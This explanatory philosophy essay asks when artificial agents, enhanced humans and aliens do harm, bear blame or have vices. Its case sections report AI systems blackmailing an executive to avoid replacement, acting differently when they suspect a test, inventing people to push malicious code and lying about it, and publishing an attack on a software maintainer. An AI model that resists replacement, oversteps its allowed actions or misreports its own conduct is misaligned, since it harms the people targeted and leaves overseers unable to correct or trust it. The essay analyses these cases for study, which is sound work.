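# Harmful Acts and Bad Traits in Artificial Agents, Enhanced Humans and Hypothetical Aliens

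## What does it mean for a non-human being to act badly or to be bad?

Moral philosophers have developed their accounts of wrongdoing, blame and vice mostly by thinking about ordinary adult humans. A smaller literature asks how far these accounts apply to other beings that do harm, or would if they existed. Besides animals, it deals mainly with artificial agents, enhanced humans and aliens. An artificial agent is a made system that pursues goals, such as a robot or a language model with access to tools. An enhanced human is a human whose mental or moral capacities technology has raised beyond the normal range. Philosophers discuss hypothetical aliens partly as a guess about what else the universe may contain, and partly to imagine a mind that reasons well but cares about different things than humans do.

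In an unpublished paper revised in 2023, *Pessimism about the value of the future*, Knutsson (2022) claims that aliens, enhanced humans and artificial beings can all act and be in ways that are bad for their own sake. He makes this claim without saying that such beings do wrong or are responsible for what they do.

### Four separate claims

To say that a being "acts badly" can mean at least four things. It can mean that the being causes harm, or that it acts harmfully, so that the harm comes from something it does and not from something that merely happens through it. It can also mean that the being is to blame, or that its act, or the trait behind the act, has final disvalue, which means being bad for its own sake, whatever it leads to.

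One example shows that these claims are distinct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a case in which a person causes an explosion by flipping a switch. Suppose the explosion injures his neighbour. If he fainted and his shoulder hit the switch as he fell, he caused the injury but did not act. If he flipped the switch to turn on the light, and had no reason to expect anything else to happen, he did act and his act was harmful, but he is not to blame. (Philosophers of action commonly count an unintended result as something a person does if it comes from something he does on purpose, as when a householder alerts a burglar by turning on a light.) If he knew about the explosives and wanted his neighbour hurt, he is to blame, but that does not settle the fourth claim. A hedonist about value thinks that suffering is the only thing bad for its own sake. She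 can condemn the man without reservation and still hold that all the badness lies in the neighbour's pain and whatever suffering follows from it, with nothing added by the act or the malice. If she is right, the third claim is true of him and the fourth is false.

Of the four claims, a later one can be true when an earlier one is false. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend and meets nobody is to blame even though he harmed no one. A man who would love to torture but never gets the chance may have a bad trait without ever having acted badly. Knutsson holds that the fourth claim can be true when the third is false.

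Comparing two cases with equal suffering helps explain the fourth claim, which is the least familiar. In one, falling debris in a storm hurts a victim. In the other, a torturer inflicts exactly the same pain on someone else. Both victims die, and nobody ever learns of either death. Anyone who thinks the torture makes the world worse than the storm does must think that the act or the cruelty is bad in itself. Someone who thinks the two are equally bad can still hold that only the torturer deserves blame.

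### Agents, patients and minds

An agent is a being that does things in pursuit of goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes the broadest sense of the word, in which anything that brings about a change in something else is an agent, so agents are virtually everywhere. In the narrower and more usual sense, only a being capable of intentional action is an agent. The definition by goals falls between these two, and philosophers disagree about the minimum required to have a goal.

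A moral agent is an agent that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Kenneth Himma's *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* treats it as comparatively uncontroversial that only agents can be moral agents and that moral agents are accountable for their behaviour under moral standards. Luciano Floridi's *Artificial agents and their moral nature* uses the term more broadly, for any entity that can perform actions with good or evil impact, and does not require free will, mental states or responsibility. The choice of word matters little, but the difference in meaning is important because software can easily be a moral agent in Floridi's sense and may still satisfy only the first two of the four claims.

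A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* says that an animal has moral status if there is a moral reason to avoid its suffering for its own sake, regardless of the consequences for others. *Moral Status* adds that such a being must have interests, and that moral agents' obligations about its treatment must rest on those interests. A car has no moral status because it has no interests. To harm a being is, roughly, to set back its interests, so every harm has a patient, but a moral agent need not have caused it. A baby is a moral patient long before it is a moral agent. Moral agents with no interests of their own are hard to find among living things, though some artificial agents might turn out to be examples.

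Welfare is how well or badly a life goes for the one who lives it. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when one has a toothache. There is presumably nothing it is like to be a thermostat. Many people believe that only conscious beings have welfare. This may well be true, but it is a theory about welfare and is not part of the definition.

A trait is a lasting disposition to act, feel or judge in a certain way, and a vice is a morally bad trait. Since a disposition can last for years without showing itself, what a being has done so far is only partial evidence of its traits.

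### Three senses of responsibility

Philosophers agree that a young child can cause an accident without being morally responsible for it. Being to blame means being morally responsible for something wrong or bad. But philosophers disagree about whether moral responsibility is a single thing or several.

The present debate goes back to an exchange between Susan Wolf and Gary Watson, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Some theories hold a person responsible for whatever comes from her "real self", roughly the values by which she governs her desires. Wolf objected in 1990 that this is only a superficial kind of responsibility. Watson replied in 1996 that it is morally serious, because it shows where the person stands on questions of value. This is attributability, the sense of responsibility in which an act shows what its agent is like. But Watson agreed with Wolf that people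 also make demands on one another and turn against those who fail to meet them, which raises a question of fairness. Watson's second sense of responsibility, accountability, is being open to moral demands, resentment and sanction. Levy's *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* summarises it by saying that a person is accountable for an act when it is fair to sanction her for it. A man whose squalid background made it overwhelmingly hard to learn respect for others may act on values that are plainly his own and still have some claim to gentler treatment.

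David Shoemaker added a third sense of responsibility, answerability, in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011). An agent is answerable for an act or attitude when one can ask the agent to justify it. He distinguishes this from attributability with the case of a serial killer's mother, who judges her son to be worthless but cannot stop caring about him. Her care reveals something deep about her, but there is no point in asking her to defend it, because it never rested on reasons. Shoemaker later developed the three senses in *Responsibility from the Margins*. According to Talbert's (2016) review of the book, each sense concerns a different side of the agent's "will" and makes different emotions fitting.

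| Sense | What it assesses | Fitting responses | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Character | Admiration or disdain | Cares and commitments of its own |
| Answerability | Judgement | Approval or disapproval | The ability to weigh reasons for and against the act |
| Accountability | Regard for others | Gratitude or anger | The ability to take up another's point of view |

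Under this scheme, an agent can merit one critical response but not another. Shoemaker thinks a psychopath can merit disdain for his cruelty even though it is out of place to be angry at him in the sense of demanding that he acknowledge what he did.

In a 2012 reply to Shoemaker, also titled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Angela Smith argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She doubts that the mother's care is as free of reasons as Shoemaker supposes, since a mother who gave the boy up at birth would probably not feel it. She also describes a woman whose obsessive-compulsive disorder keeps her indoors for fear of contamination. The disorder explains much of what the woman does, yet nobody calls her a coward. Smith argues that this is because words like "coward" presuppose answerability, and the woman is not answerable for her disorder.

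Smith uses one of Shoemaker's own examples to argue that accountability is not a separate sense of responsibility. George gives his wife Martha carnations every anniversary, although she has hinted for years that she wants something else, and she eventually gives up on him in disappointment. In a second story, Martha discovers that George has had several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker regards George as answerable in the first story and accountable in the second. Smith asks what happens if Martha finally loses her temper over the carnations. She argues that George is the same man doing the same thing, so his responsibility cannot have changed in kind, and that the affairs are just a much worse failing.

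Smith seems right about George. But George is an adult with all the relevant capacities, so he is a poor test of whether a being can have some of them without the others. Most of the non-human candidates do have some and lack others, so the choice between the two views matters more for them than for George. If Smith is right, a being has no moral responsibility if it makes no sense to demand a justification from it, and calling it cruel at most describes it. On Shoemaker's view, the same being may be responsible in one sense and not in another. Neither view by itself settles the separate dispute over how much moral competence (the ability to recognise moral reasons and respond to them) blame requires.

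### Bad for the agent, or bad for the world

Knutsson also distinguishes two forms of final disvalue, both of which he finds reasonable. An act or trait has disvalue for a being if it lowers the welfare of the one who acts or has the trait. One may think, for example, that being a torturer makes the torturer's life go worse for him, even if he sleeps well and never regrets anything. An act or trait has disvalue simpliciter if it makes the world worse, and one may think the torturer's cruelty does this whether or not it is bad for him or anyone else.

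Knutsson usually has the first form in mind. It has implications for the value of the world only if that value depends at least partly on the welfare of those who live in it, which few people will deny. The first form also has a limit that matters a good deal for artificial agents. A thing with no welfare cannot have its welfare lowered, so if welfare requires consciousness, nothing an unconscious machine does can be bad for the machine. Disvalue simpliciter has no such limit, so anyone who denies that an unconscious machine's acts can have it needs some other reason.

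### Seven cases

The definitions are easier to test on particular beings, and seven will serve.

A hurricane that kills forty people has no goals and no welfare. On almost any view, only the first of the four claims is true of it.

When a well-fed cat repeatedly catches and releases a mouse until it dies, the cat is clearly acting. The same behaviour in a person would be cruelty, yet few people think that the cat does wrong. Shoemaker's theory allows that animals may lack the kind of character that attributability requires.

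Suppose a human psychopath swindles a widow out of her savings and enjoys her distress. He can recite the rules he is breaking, but he has little or no capacity to see her distress as a reason to stop.

In a hypothetical case, a planning program that has no experiences steers the forklifts in a warehouse. Its only goal is to move goods quickly. It predicts where the workers will be, and in its past data they step aside when a forklift comes close. One day a worker does not step aside, and the forklift crushes his leg.

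A conscious artificial agent, one with subjective experience, does the same job in the same way and injures the same worker. Any moral difference between this agent and the one without consciousness must come from consciousness or from something that consciousness brings with it. It is sometimes useful to suppose that the conscious agent also understands what the injury means to the worker.

Suppose aliens arrive who plan, argue and keep their promises to one another. They know that humans feel pain, but they burn an inhabited valley to clear a landing site because they don't see human pain as a reason not to. Comparing such aliens with psychopaths is an established approach, as in *Accountability, Aliens, and Psychopaths*, Talbert's (2012) reply to Shoemaker. But unlike psychopaths, who lack something that most humans have, these aliens are healthy members of their own species.

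The last example is an enhanced human, a financier whose implant lets her foresee the effects of her decisions years further ahead than anyone else can and read other people's feelings almost without error. She uses both abilities to ruin a rival slowly, knowing at every stage what it is like for him.

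## When does a being do harm rather than merely cause it?

A cat does something when it kills a mouse, whereas a hurricane merely causes deaths. Accounts of agency try to explain this difference. The least demanding accounts require only that a goal steer the being's behaviour, while the most demanding also require beliefs, desires and intentions. All of them agree that the hurricane only causes harm and that the psychopath does it, but they disagree about the warehouse program, and so about whether existing artificial agents do harm or only cause it.

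### Behaviour with a goal

Computer science definitions of "agent" are often very broad. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook counts anything as an agent if one can view it as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (*Defining Agency*, 2009) object that many such definitions rest on terms like "action" that need explaining just as much as "agent" does.

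A better test is whether a system would change its behaviour if the behaviour's effects changed. *Agency from a causal perspective*, an essay on goal-directed systems, gives the example of Mr Jones, whose sprinkler makes his grass greener. If it stopped doing so, he would presumably leave it off. Similarly, a cat whose pounce fails tries something else, and the warehouse program picks a new route when the old one becomes slow. A hurricane never changes course because of where the course leads. A thermostat falls in between. It turns the heating on in a cold room, but if someone swapped the heater for a cooler, it would keep cooling the cold room indefinitely. The essay treats agency as a matter of degree, which also depends on how many options a system has and how much its choices affect.

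Patrick Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) argues that whether a system has goals depends on how it learned, and that only reinforcement learning produces agents. In supervised learning, engineers train a system to give the correct answers to a set of examples. In reinforcement learning, they train it with rewards that depend on what its outputs bring about. Both kinds of system learn which outputs to give in response to which inputs, which is enough for agency by the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria. But only reinforcement learning is sensitive to the outputs' instrumental value, meaning what they are good for. Suppose a program trained on labelled photographs classifies a dangerous mole as harmless and the patient dies. The program has caused harm, but on Butlin's view it is not an agent, so it has not done harm, because nothing in its training made it choose labels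 for the sake of their consequences.

Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that artificial reinforcement learners satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency. He adds that those that use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something one may reasonably call acting for reasons. If the warehouse program learned its job through rewards, it is one of these, because it predicts where the workers will be and chooses a route accordingly. But all its reasons concern speed, and acting for reasons in this sense falls well short of acting for moral reasons. Large language models are a mixed case because developers first train them to predict text and then usually apply reinforcement learning.

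Barandiaran and his co-authors would still exclude the program. They think an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings as an individual, be the source of its own activity, and regulate that activity by some norm. Even a very simple cell can do all this by pumping ions through its membrane to keep itself intact. A robot, by contrast, is an individual only because its designers and users find it convenient to treat its connected parts as one thing. Barandiaran and his co-authors argue that an agent's identity cannot depend on an observer, because the observer's identity would then need another observer, and so on without end. They conclude that an agent must help to sustain itself through what it does.

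The warehouse program fails this test because nothing it does keeps it in existence. Tomczyk points out in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the three conditions do not mention being alive, so a different machine might pass.

The ability to sustain oneself is probably not what separates doing harm from merely causing it. If a patient kept alive by hospital machines dictates a libellous letter about her brother, she does him harm rather than merely causing it. A defender of the account can reply, correctly, that her cells still maintain themselves, but it is hard to see why their metabolism should decide whether she did anything to her brother.

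### Beliefs and desires

In *True Believers* (1981), Daniel Dennett argues that a being has beliefs and desires if one can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it has them and acts sensibly on them. He calls this way of predicting the intentional stance. His approach, a form of interpretationism, places no conditions on what a being is made of or how it sustains itself. Someone playing against a chess computer can often foresee its next move by supposing that it wants to win and has noticed that her queen is exposed. She could not do so by working out what each circuit will do. Likewise, a worker can predict the forklift's route by supposing that the warehouse program wants the goods moved quickly and believes that the short aisle is clear. Supposing that a hurricane wants to reach land does not help forecasters predict its path, so Dennett's test gives no reason to credit it with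 desires.

People can describe almost anything as wanting something, even a lectern, which in Dennett's example wants to stay where it is. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, state the problem formally. They treat an agent as a part of a causal model that responds rationally to some utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. If any utility function is allowed, everything is an agent, because any behaviour is rational for a being that is indifferent between all outcomes. Calling something an agent then predicts nothing about it. They therefore define a "non-trivial" agent as one whose behaviour also differs between at least two settings of the rest of the model. This excludes the lectern but not everything that merely reacts, so we still need Dennett's further point that talk of beliefs and desires should predict something that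 people could not easily have predicted without it.

Jørgensen and colleagues apply the same idea to groups. In a common type of learning system, one component (the actor) chooses actions that a second component (the critic) will rate highly, while the critic tries to predict the reward accurately. Neither component aims at the reward, but together they behave as though they did. So several artificial agents could together do a harm that none of them aims at individually.

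In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Donald Davidson holds that a person acts for a reason when a desire, together with a belief about how to satisfy it, causes what he does. In *Agency* (1971), he adds that someone is the agent of an event if what he does is intentional under at least one description. On this view, "driving the forklift down the aisle" and "crushing the worker's leg" describe the same event. If the program drives down the aisle intentionally, it also crushes the leg, though not intentionally.

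Beliefs and desires must also cause the act in the right way. Davidson imagines a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of a companion on his rope and knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought upsets him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire cause his companion to fall, but he does not let go intentionally. The same could happen in a machine. Suppose a control program calculates that the quickest route runs straight through the worker, and the calculation overheats a circuit, so that the forklift lurches into him. The calculation caused the injury, but the program never selected the route. Philosophers still disagree about what the right way is.

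It is harder to say whether the program has beliefs at all. In *Thought and Talk* (1975), Davidson argues that only a creature that can interpret the speech of others has beliefs, because having a belief requires grasping that it could be false. On this view a cat has no beliefs and, strictly speaking, does nothing to the mouse. Many people will see this as a reason to reject the requirement, which they can do while keeping the causal account of action. In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) propose criteria for agency in AI systems that resemble this more modest account: the action is grounded in beliefs and desires, it coheres with a model of the world, and its causes can be traced. The warehouse program might meet all three, because its predictions about the workers and its preference for speed jointly produce the route. Some philosophers hold that nothing unconscious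 has real beliefs or desires. If they are right, only the conscious version of the agent could meet the criteria.

| What agency requires | Hurricane | Cat | Warehouse program | Conscious artificial agent | Psychopath, aliens, financier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from the value of outcomes (Butlin) | No | Yes | Yes, if it learned through rewards | Yes, if it learned through rewards | Yes |
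| Helping to sustain itself (Barandiaran and colleagues) | No | Yes | No | Only if it maintains itself | Yes |
| Behaviour that beliefs and desires predict (Dennett) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beliefs and desires that cause the act (Davidson) | No | No on his own view of belief, yes on a modest one | No on his own view, perhaps on a modest one | Probably, if it understands language | Yes |

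The accounts cannot be ranked from weakest to strongest. A bacterium meets the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues but not Davidson's, while a talking machine that cannot maintain itself might meet Davidson's but not theirs. The psychopath, the aliens and the financier count as agents on every account, so any doubt about blaming them must rest on something other than their agency.

A being seems to do harm, rather than merely cause it, if it has a goal and some sensitivity to consequences. Davidson's view of belief implies that a cat, like a hurricane, merely causes harm, which is much harder to accept than the conclusion that a warehouse program can injure someone. Whether the program is also to blame is a separate question.

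### A measure of blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, offer a way to calculate how blameworthy an agent is for a bad outcome. They compare the act the agent chose with an alternative that it could have chosen, and ask how much the choice raised the probability of the outcome. They then apply a discount if the alternative would have cost the agent more. For an act a, an alternative a′ and an outcome φ, the degree of blameworthiness is

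db(a, a′, φ) = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

Here δ is the probability of φ given a minus its probability given a′, or zero if that difference is negative. The expected costs of the two acts are c(a) and c(a′). The person making the assessment chooses N, which must be larger than the cost of any available act. The larger N is, the less the cost of acting better excuses the agent.

Suppose the warehouse program can send a forklift down an aisle at full speed or slow it down near the workers. The risk of injury is 0.30 at full speed and 0.05 at low speed, so δ is 0.25. Slowing down costs 2 units more, and N is 10, so the discount factor is (10 − 2) / 10, or 0.8. The degree of blameworthiness for an injury is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20.

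When there are several alternatives, the overall degree is the highest that any of them gives. Suppose the program could also stop the forklift whenever someone is in the aisle, which removes the risk but costs 6 units more than driving at full speed. Stopping gives 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.12, so the overall degree remains 0.20. If N is 100 and the program does exactly the same thing, slowing down gives 0.245 and stopping gives 0.282, which becomes the overall degree.

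The discount fits common intuitions about blame. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, people do not usually blame him for Tom's death, even though his choice determined whether Tom died. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure costs by the agent's own utility function. If the aliens intensely dislike moving their landing site, the cost of moving it is higher, and for a fixed N they become less blameworthy for burning the valley, even though a strong preference for convenience is a poor excuse for killing people. An assessor can correct for this by raising N, but the formula does not supply the moral judgement needed to do so.

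Probabilities raise a similar problem. In the program's past data, workers step aside, so it might estimate the risk as close to zero, and its score would then be close to zero too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not think an agent's own estimate should always count. If a doctor is too lazy to read a warning about a drug and his patient dies, they would use the probabilities he should have had. This makes sense because the doctor had a duty to read the warning. It is less clear what the program should have believed. If its designers gave it unrepresentative data, they were the ones who failed to find out the real risk.

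A simple planner can therefore have a positive score, because the calculation needs only a set of options, probabilities for their outcomes, and costs. The planner need not understand what an injury is, let alone see a reason to avoid one. A high score also does not show that a human has done wrong. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one has a score of 1 for that one death if the alternative has no extra cost, yet most people think he may divert it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat blameworthiness in this sense as one ingredient of moral responsibility, along with causation and intention.

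Their definition of intention is more useful for telling the cases apart. Roughly, an agent intends to affect an outcome if it would have had no reason to prefer its act had that outcome been certain to happen anyway. The full definition compares the act with a chosen set of alternatives and identifies the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make another act at least as good. In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus for an inheritance, knowing that Sibella will be at the same table. Louis would have had no reason to plant the bomb if Rufus had been going to die anyway, but he would still have planted it if Sibella had been. So he intends Rufus's death and not hers.

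On this definition, the program does not intend the worker's injury, because the injury does nothing to speed up the goods. The aliens do not intend the deaths in the valley either, if all they want is a clear site. The financier does intend her rival's ruin. A grave wrong can be unintended in this sense, as Sibella's death also shows. But the definition suggests that researchers can check whether an artificial agent's harmful behaviour stops when it no longer serves a purpose.

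### Blackmail in a simulated company

The best-known experiments of this kind come from the AI company Anthropic. In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave sixteen language models from several developers control of an email account at an invented company. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to prevent the replacement.

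Some of the evidence points to intention. In many runs, the models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was a way to avoid replacement and that it was unethical, and then sent the message. Written reasoning is not a fully reliable record of what produces a model's behaviour, but comparisons between scenarios also support this reading. The blackmail almost disappeared when the model faced neither replacement nor a conflict between its assigned goal and the company's plans, which suggests that the threat mattered in roughly the way that Rufus's inheritance mattered to Louis.

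Role-play is a plausible alternative explanation. *Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) suggests thinking of a dialogue system as playing a character drawn from the text it learned from. An inbox that contains both a threat and a compromising secret looks like the opening of a thriller, and a model might simply continue the story. To examine this, Lynch and colleagues sorted the runs of Claude Opus 4 by what the model wrote in its reasoning about the situation. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the scenario was real and in 6.5% of those where it stated that the scenario was a test.

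This is the opposite of what one would expect if the model blackmailed people only because it thought nothing was at stake. The result does not rule out role-play, because saying that the situation is real could be part of the role. The researchers also did not control which statement the model made in each run, so something else could have caused both the statement and the blackmail.

A model can still perform actions while playing a role. If it plays a blackmailer while controlling a real email account, a real person receives the threat, and the model still adapts its behaviour to the character's aim. Role-play does raise doubt about whether the aim belongs to the model in any lasting way, but that matters more for the model's traits than for whether it did something on this occasion.

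Later results are harder to interpret. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), Anthropic reported a large drop in harmful behaviour in tests like these, but the model also wrote far more often that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed some of the internal patterns associated with this recognition, harmful behaviour increased in some tests, so part of the improvement may have depended on it.

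### Unsanctioned actions on the live internet

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was giving agents a simulated computer network to attack while allowing them access to the real internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published that August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (about 3%). Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence.

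In the most serious case, this agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, though no one had told it to deceive anybody. He refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The attempt matters for agency because each step served the next and the agent changed its approach when it met resistance. When another user reported the code as malicious, the agent denied wrongdoing, then replaced the harmful part with a new version while claiming to have corrected an accidental mistake, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) describes. A system that only reproduces familiar text might make a false statement by chance, so a series of false statements that all help the same plan is much better evidence that the system is using them as means.

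The security writer Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). A genie in a story grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. The comparison fits this case well, since the agent was trying to complete the task it had been set. The task was to attack a simulated target, and AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes in its account of the technical report that the agents had also received no explicit list of what they must not do on the internet. The agent therefore made its own decision to deceive strangers while pursuing a goal the evaluators had set.

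The set-up was also faulty. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond the permitted scope. This makes its conduct more understandable, as it would be for an employee given an impossible target. But the error cannot fully explain the conduct, because some agents did the same when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

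The hardest question is whether the agent knew that its targets were real. At one point it wrote in its reasoning, "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real." (GitHub is the website that hosted the project.) But iTnews reports that the agent appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise, after coincidental matches led it to two people unconnected to the test. AISI describes the evidence about the agent's beliefs as mixed.

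Davidson's point about descriptions applies here. If a soldier on a training exercise shoots a man with live rounds that he thinks are blanks, he intentionally fires at the man but does not intentionally wound him. Similarly, the agent may have intended to deceive the person it was writing to without intending to deceive anyone outside the exercise. In both cases the mistake affects blame and may remove the intention to harm, but the soldier and the agent have still acted. The parallel would be weaker if the agent had not cared whether the developers were real. Someone who fires without checking whether his rounds are live is reckless, and an agent with serious doubts about its situation could be reckless too, if it is capable of recklessness.

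XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better. Anthropic and AISI reportedly agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. If it came from awareness, it may not carry over to situations that the models take to be real.

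### An attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026, outside any test, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting library Matplotlib, after he rejected its code contribution. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a system for running AI agents with little supervision. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh interprets the attack as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. He writes that someone may have told the agent to write the piece or to retaliate against anyone who crossed it, or that the agent may have acted without such an instruction, guided by a file that describes its personality and that it can edit. The default version of the file encourages agents to have opinions and be resourceful, and Shambaugh thinks an agent with such a description could have treated the rejection as an attack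 on its identity.

The person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he called the project a "social experiment" and said he had neither commissioned the post nor read it before it appeared. He also apologised. His account supports the second explanation, but he had an obvious interest in giving it, and his anonymity makes it hard to check.

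This case offers less evidence of intention than the AISI case. The post had a recognisable purpose and came soon after the rejection. But this is a single episode, with no comparison to show what the agent would have done if Shambaugh had accepted the code, or if attacking him could not have helped. The agent may also have been role-playing, since its personality file described an opinionated programmer, and a model given that description may write what such a programmer would write after a rejection.

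Shambaugh thinks it makes little difference whether a human was behind the attack, because one person with a hundred agents could harass thousands of people either way. That seems right about the danger, but the difference matters more for blame, because a person who orders an attack is responsible for it in a way that a careless operator is not. Whether the agent did anything is a separate question. A ghostwriter who writes a smear for a client has still written it, and if the agent was trying to get its code accepted, or even just to carry out an order, then attacking Shambaugh was something it did.

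After the incident, another AI system probably merely caused harm. The news site Ars Technica published an article about the attack with quotations that Shambaugh had never written, and later admitted that they were AI fabrications. Shambaugh guesses that the journalists asked a chatbot to collect quotations from his site, which blocks such systems, and that it produced plausible ones instead. If he is right, misrepresenting him to readers did not serve any goal that the chatbot was pursuing. On the less demanding accounts of agency, the chatbot may still have acted when it answered the request, and misrepresented him in doing so. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, though, it did not intend to misrepresent him, whereas the agent that attacked him may well have intended to damage his reputation.

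## What would make a trait of a non-human being a vice?

A lasting disposition to cause harm is not always a vice. Arsenic stays poisonous for centuries, but it has no vice, partly because it is not an agent. Agents can also have harmful dispositions that are not vices. A surgeon whose hands begin to tremble with age becomes dangerous to her patients without becoming a worse person. The warehouse program has a lasting tendency to hit workers who do not step aside, and it is not obvious whether this is more like the surgeon's tremor or more like callousness.

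### Choice, feeling and judgement

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle treats a vice as a settled state of character that shows in both what someone chooses and what he enjoys. The self-indulgent man, who chases every pleasure because he thinks he should, has a vice in the strict sense. The weak-willed man, who gives in to pleasure against his own judgment and regrets it, does not. Aristotle holds that animals have neither virtues nor vices. He finds brutishness more frightening than vice but less bad, because a beast lacks the faculty of reason, which vice corrupts.

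On this account, the cat is not cruel to the mouse, but the financier is cruel if ruining people is her settled policy and she enjoys it. A machine that feels nothing could meet only the part of the account about choice.

Other philosophers require less. Thomas Hurka identifies vice with wrong attitudes to good and evil, such as pleasure in someone else's pain. Smith asks whether a trait reflects evaluative judgements, which are judgements about what matters or what counts as a reason. On her view, it makes no sense to ask someone to justify their height or heartbeat, because these reflect no such judgement. "Why are you so short?" can only be a request for causes. Contempt and a habit of never noticing that a colleague is upset usually do reflect what a person takes to be important, even if the person has never thought about it.

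Smith adds that a trait such as racism consists only of particular attitudes, with no further state behind them. Most racists do not think of themselves as racists, so their racism can hardly rest on a judgement that racism is a good thing to have. It consists of contempt for certain people, refusal to hire them and so on. If she is right, anyone looking for cruelty in a machine should look for particular attitudes, such as treating a person's pain as a reason in favour of an action.

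Hubbs (2013), in *Answerability without Answers*, defends the same approach and illustrates its lower limit with a puppy that destroys a couch. The owner can sensibly scold and train the puppy, but cannot sensibly ask it to justify what it did. Hubbs also draws on Elizabeth Anscombe's work on the question "Why?" to distinguish two kinds of explanation. Sneezing is useful because it wards off germs, but nobody sneezes because she sees the good in it. Someone with an allergy, by contrast, turns down bacon because she sees that eating it would harm her.

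The warehouse program resembles the woman with the allergy in that it takes the short aisle because it rates speed highly. But it has no view about injuries, so asking why it cared more about the schedule than about the worker's leg is like asking the puppy about the couch. Its tendency to hit people therefore seems closer to the surgeon's tremor. If callousness were just a lack of concern, the program would be callous, but so would arsenic. A lack of concern seems to be a vice only in a being that has some grasp of what it ought to be concerned about.

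Hubbs argues that people can be answerable for attitudes they cannot explain. For example, a man may know that his racial attitudes have no basis and still treat people insultingly because of them. Language models raise a different problem because they can give a fluent reason for almost anything they do, such as insulting a user, whether or not an evaluative judgement produced the behaviour. A model's good answer to "Why?" is therefore weak evidence of such a judgement, and researchers have to look at how the model behaves across many situations and at what happens inside it.

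### Attitudes that nobody chose

Adams (1985) argues in *Involuntary Sins* that many human faults are not chosen, which suggests that a machine's dispositions could be vices even though it does not choose them. A man who is furious with a friend for no good reason, but says nothing, deserves credit for his restraint, yet his anger is still a fault. Another man treats his partner almost impeccably because he wants to be the one in the right. His offence lies in this motive, which he did not choose and may not know about.

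One difficulty with the natural view that people are to blame for such attitudes only if earlier choices produced them is that looking for a blameworthy choice keeps leading to more faults that nobody chose. Adams asks the reader to imagine a man who discovers that he resents a woman who has made great sacrifices for him. The resentment may have grown from his treating her badly in the past, but he treated her badly because he was already ungrateful. Perhaps he should have noticed the ingratitude sooner and resisted it, but he failed to notice because he cared more about thinking well of himself than about the truth, and he did not choose that either.

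Adams applies this even to people whose upbringing gave them no real chance to learn better. The philosopher Alan Donagan had suggested that an officer raised from childhood in the Hitler Youth might not be to blame for failing to understand his duty to noncombatants. Adams replies that the officer's beliefs are part of who he is morally and that he deserves reproach for them, though he may be a victim of his education and so have a claim to mercy. Adams does not think the state should punish anyone for an attitude alone.

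Adams must then explain why people are not to blame for every undesirable condition, including pneumonia and low intelligence. He tentatively proposes that a person is directly responsible for a state of mind if it is directed at something and responds to data "rich enough to permit a fairly adequate ethical appreciation" of that thing. The officer has rich enough data because he knows that the noncombatants are human beings, even if nobody ever told him they have rights. Young children often lack such data. People are not directly responsible for hunger because it is a simple response to the state of the body.

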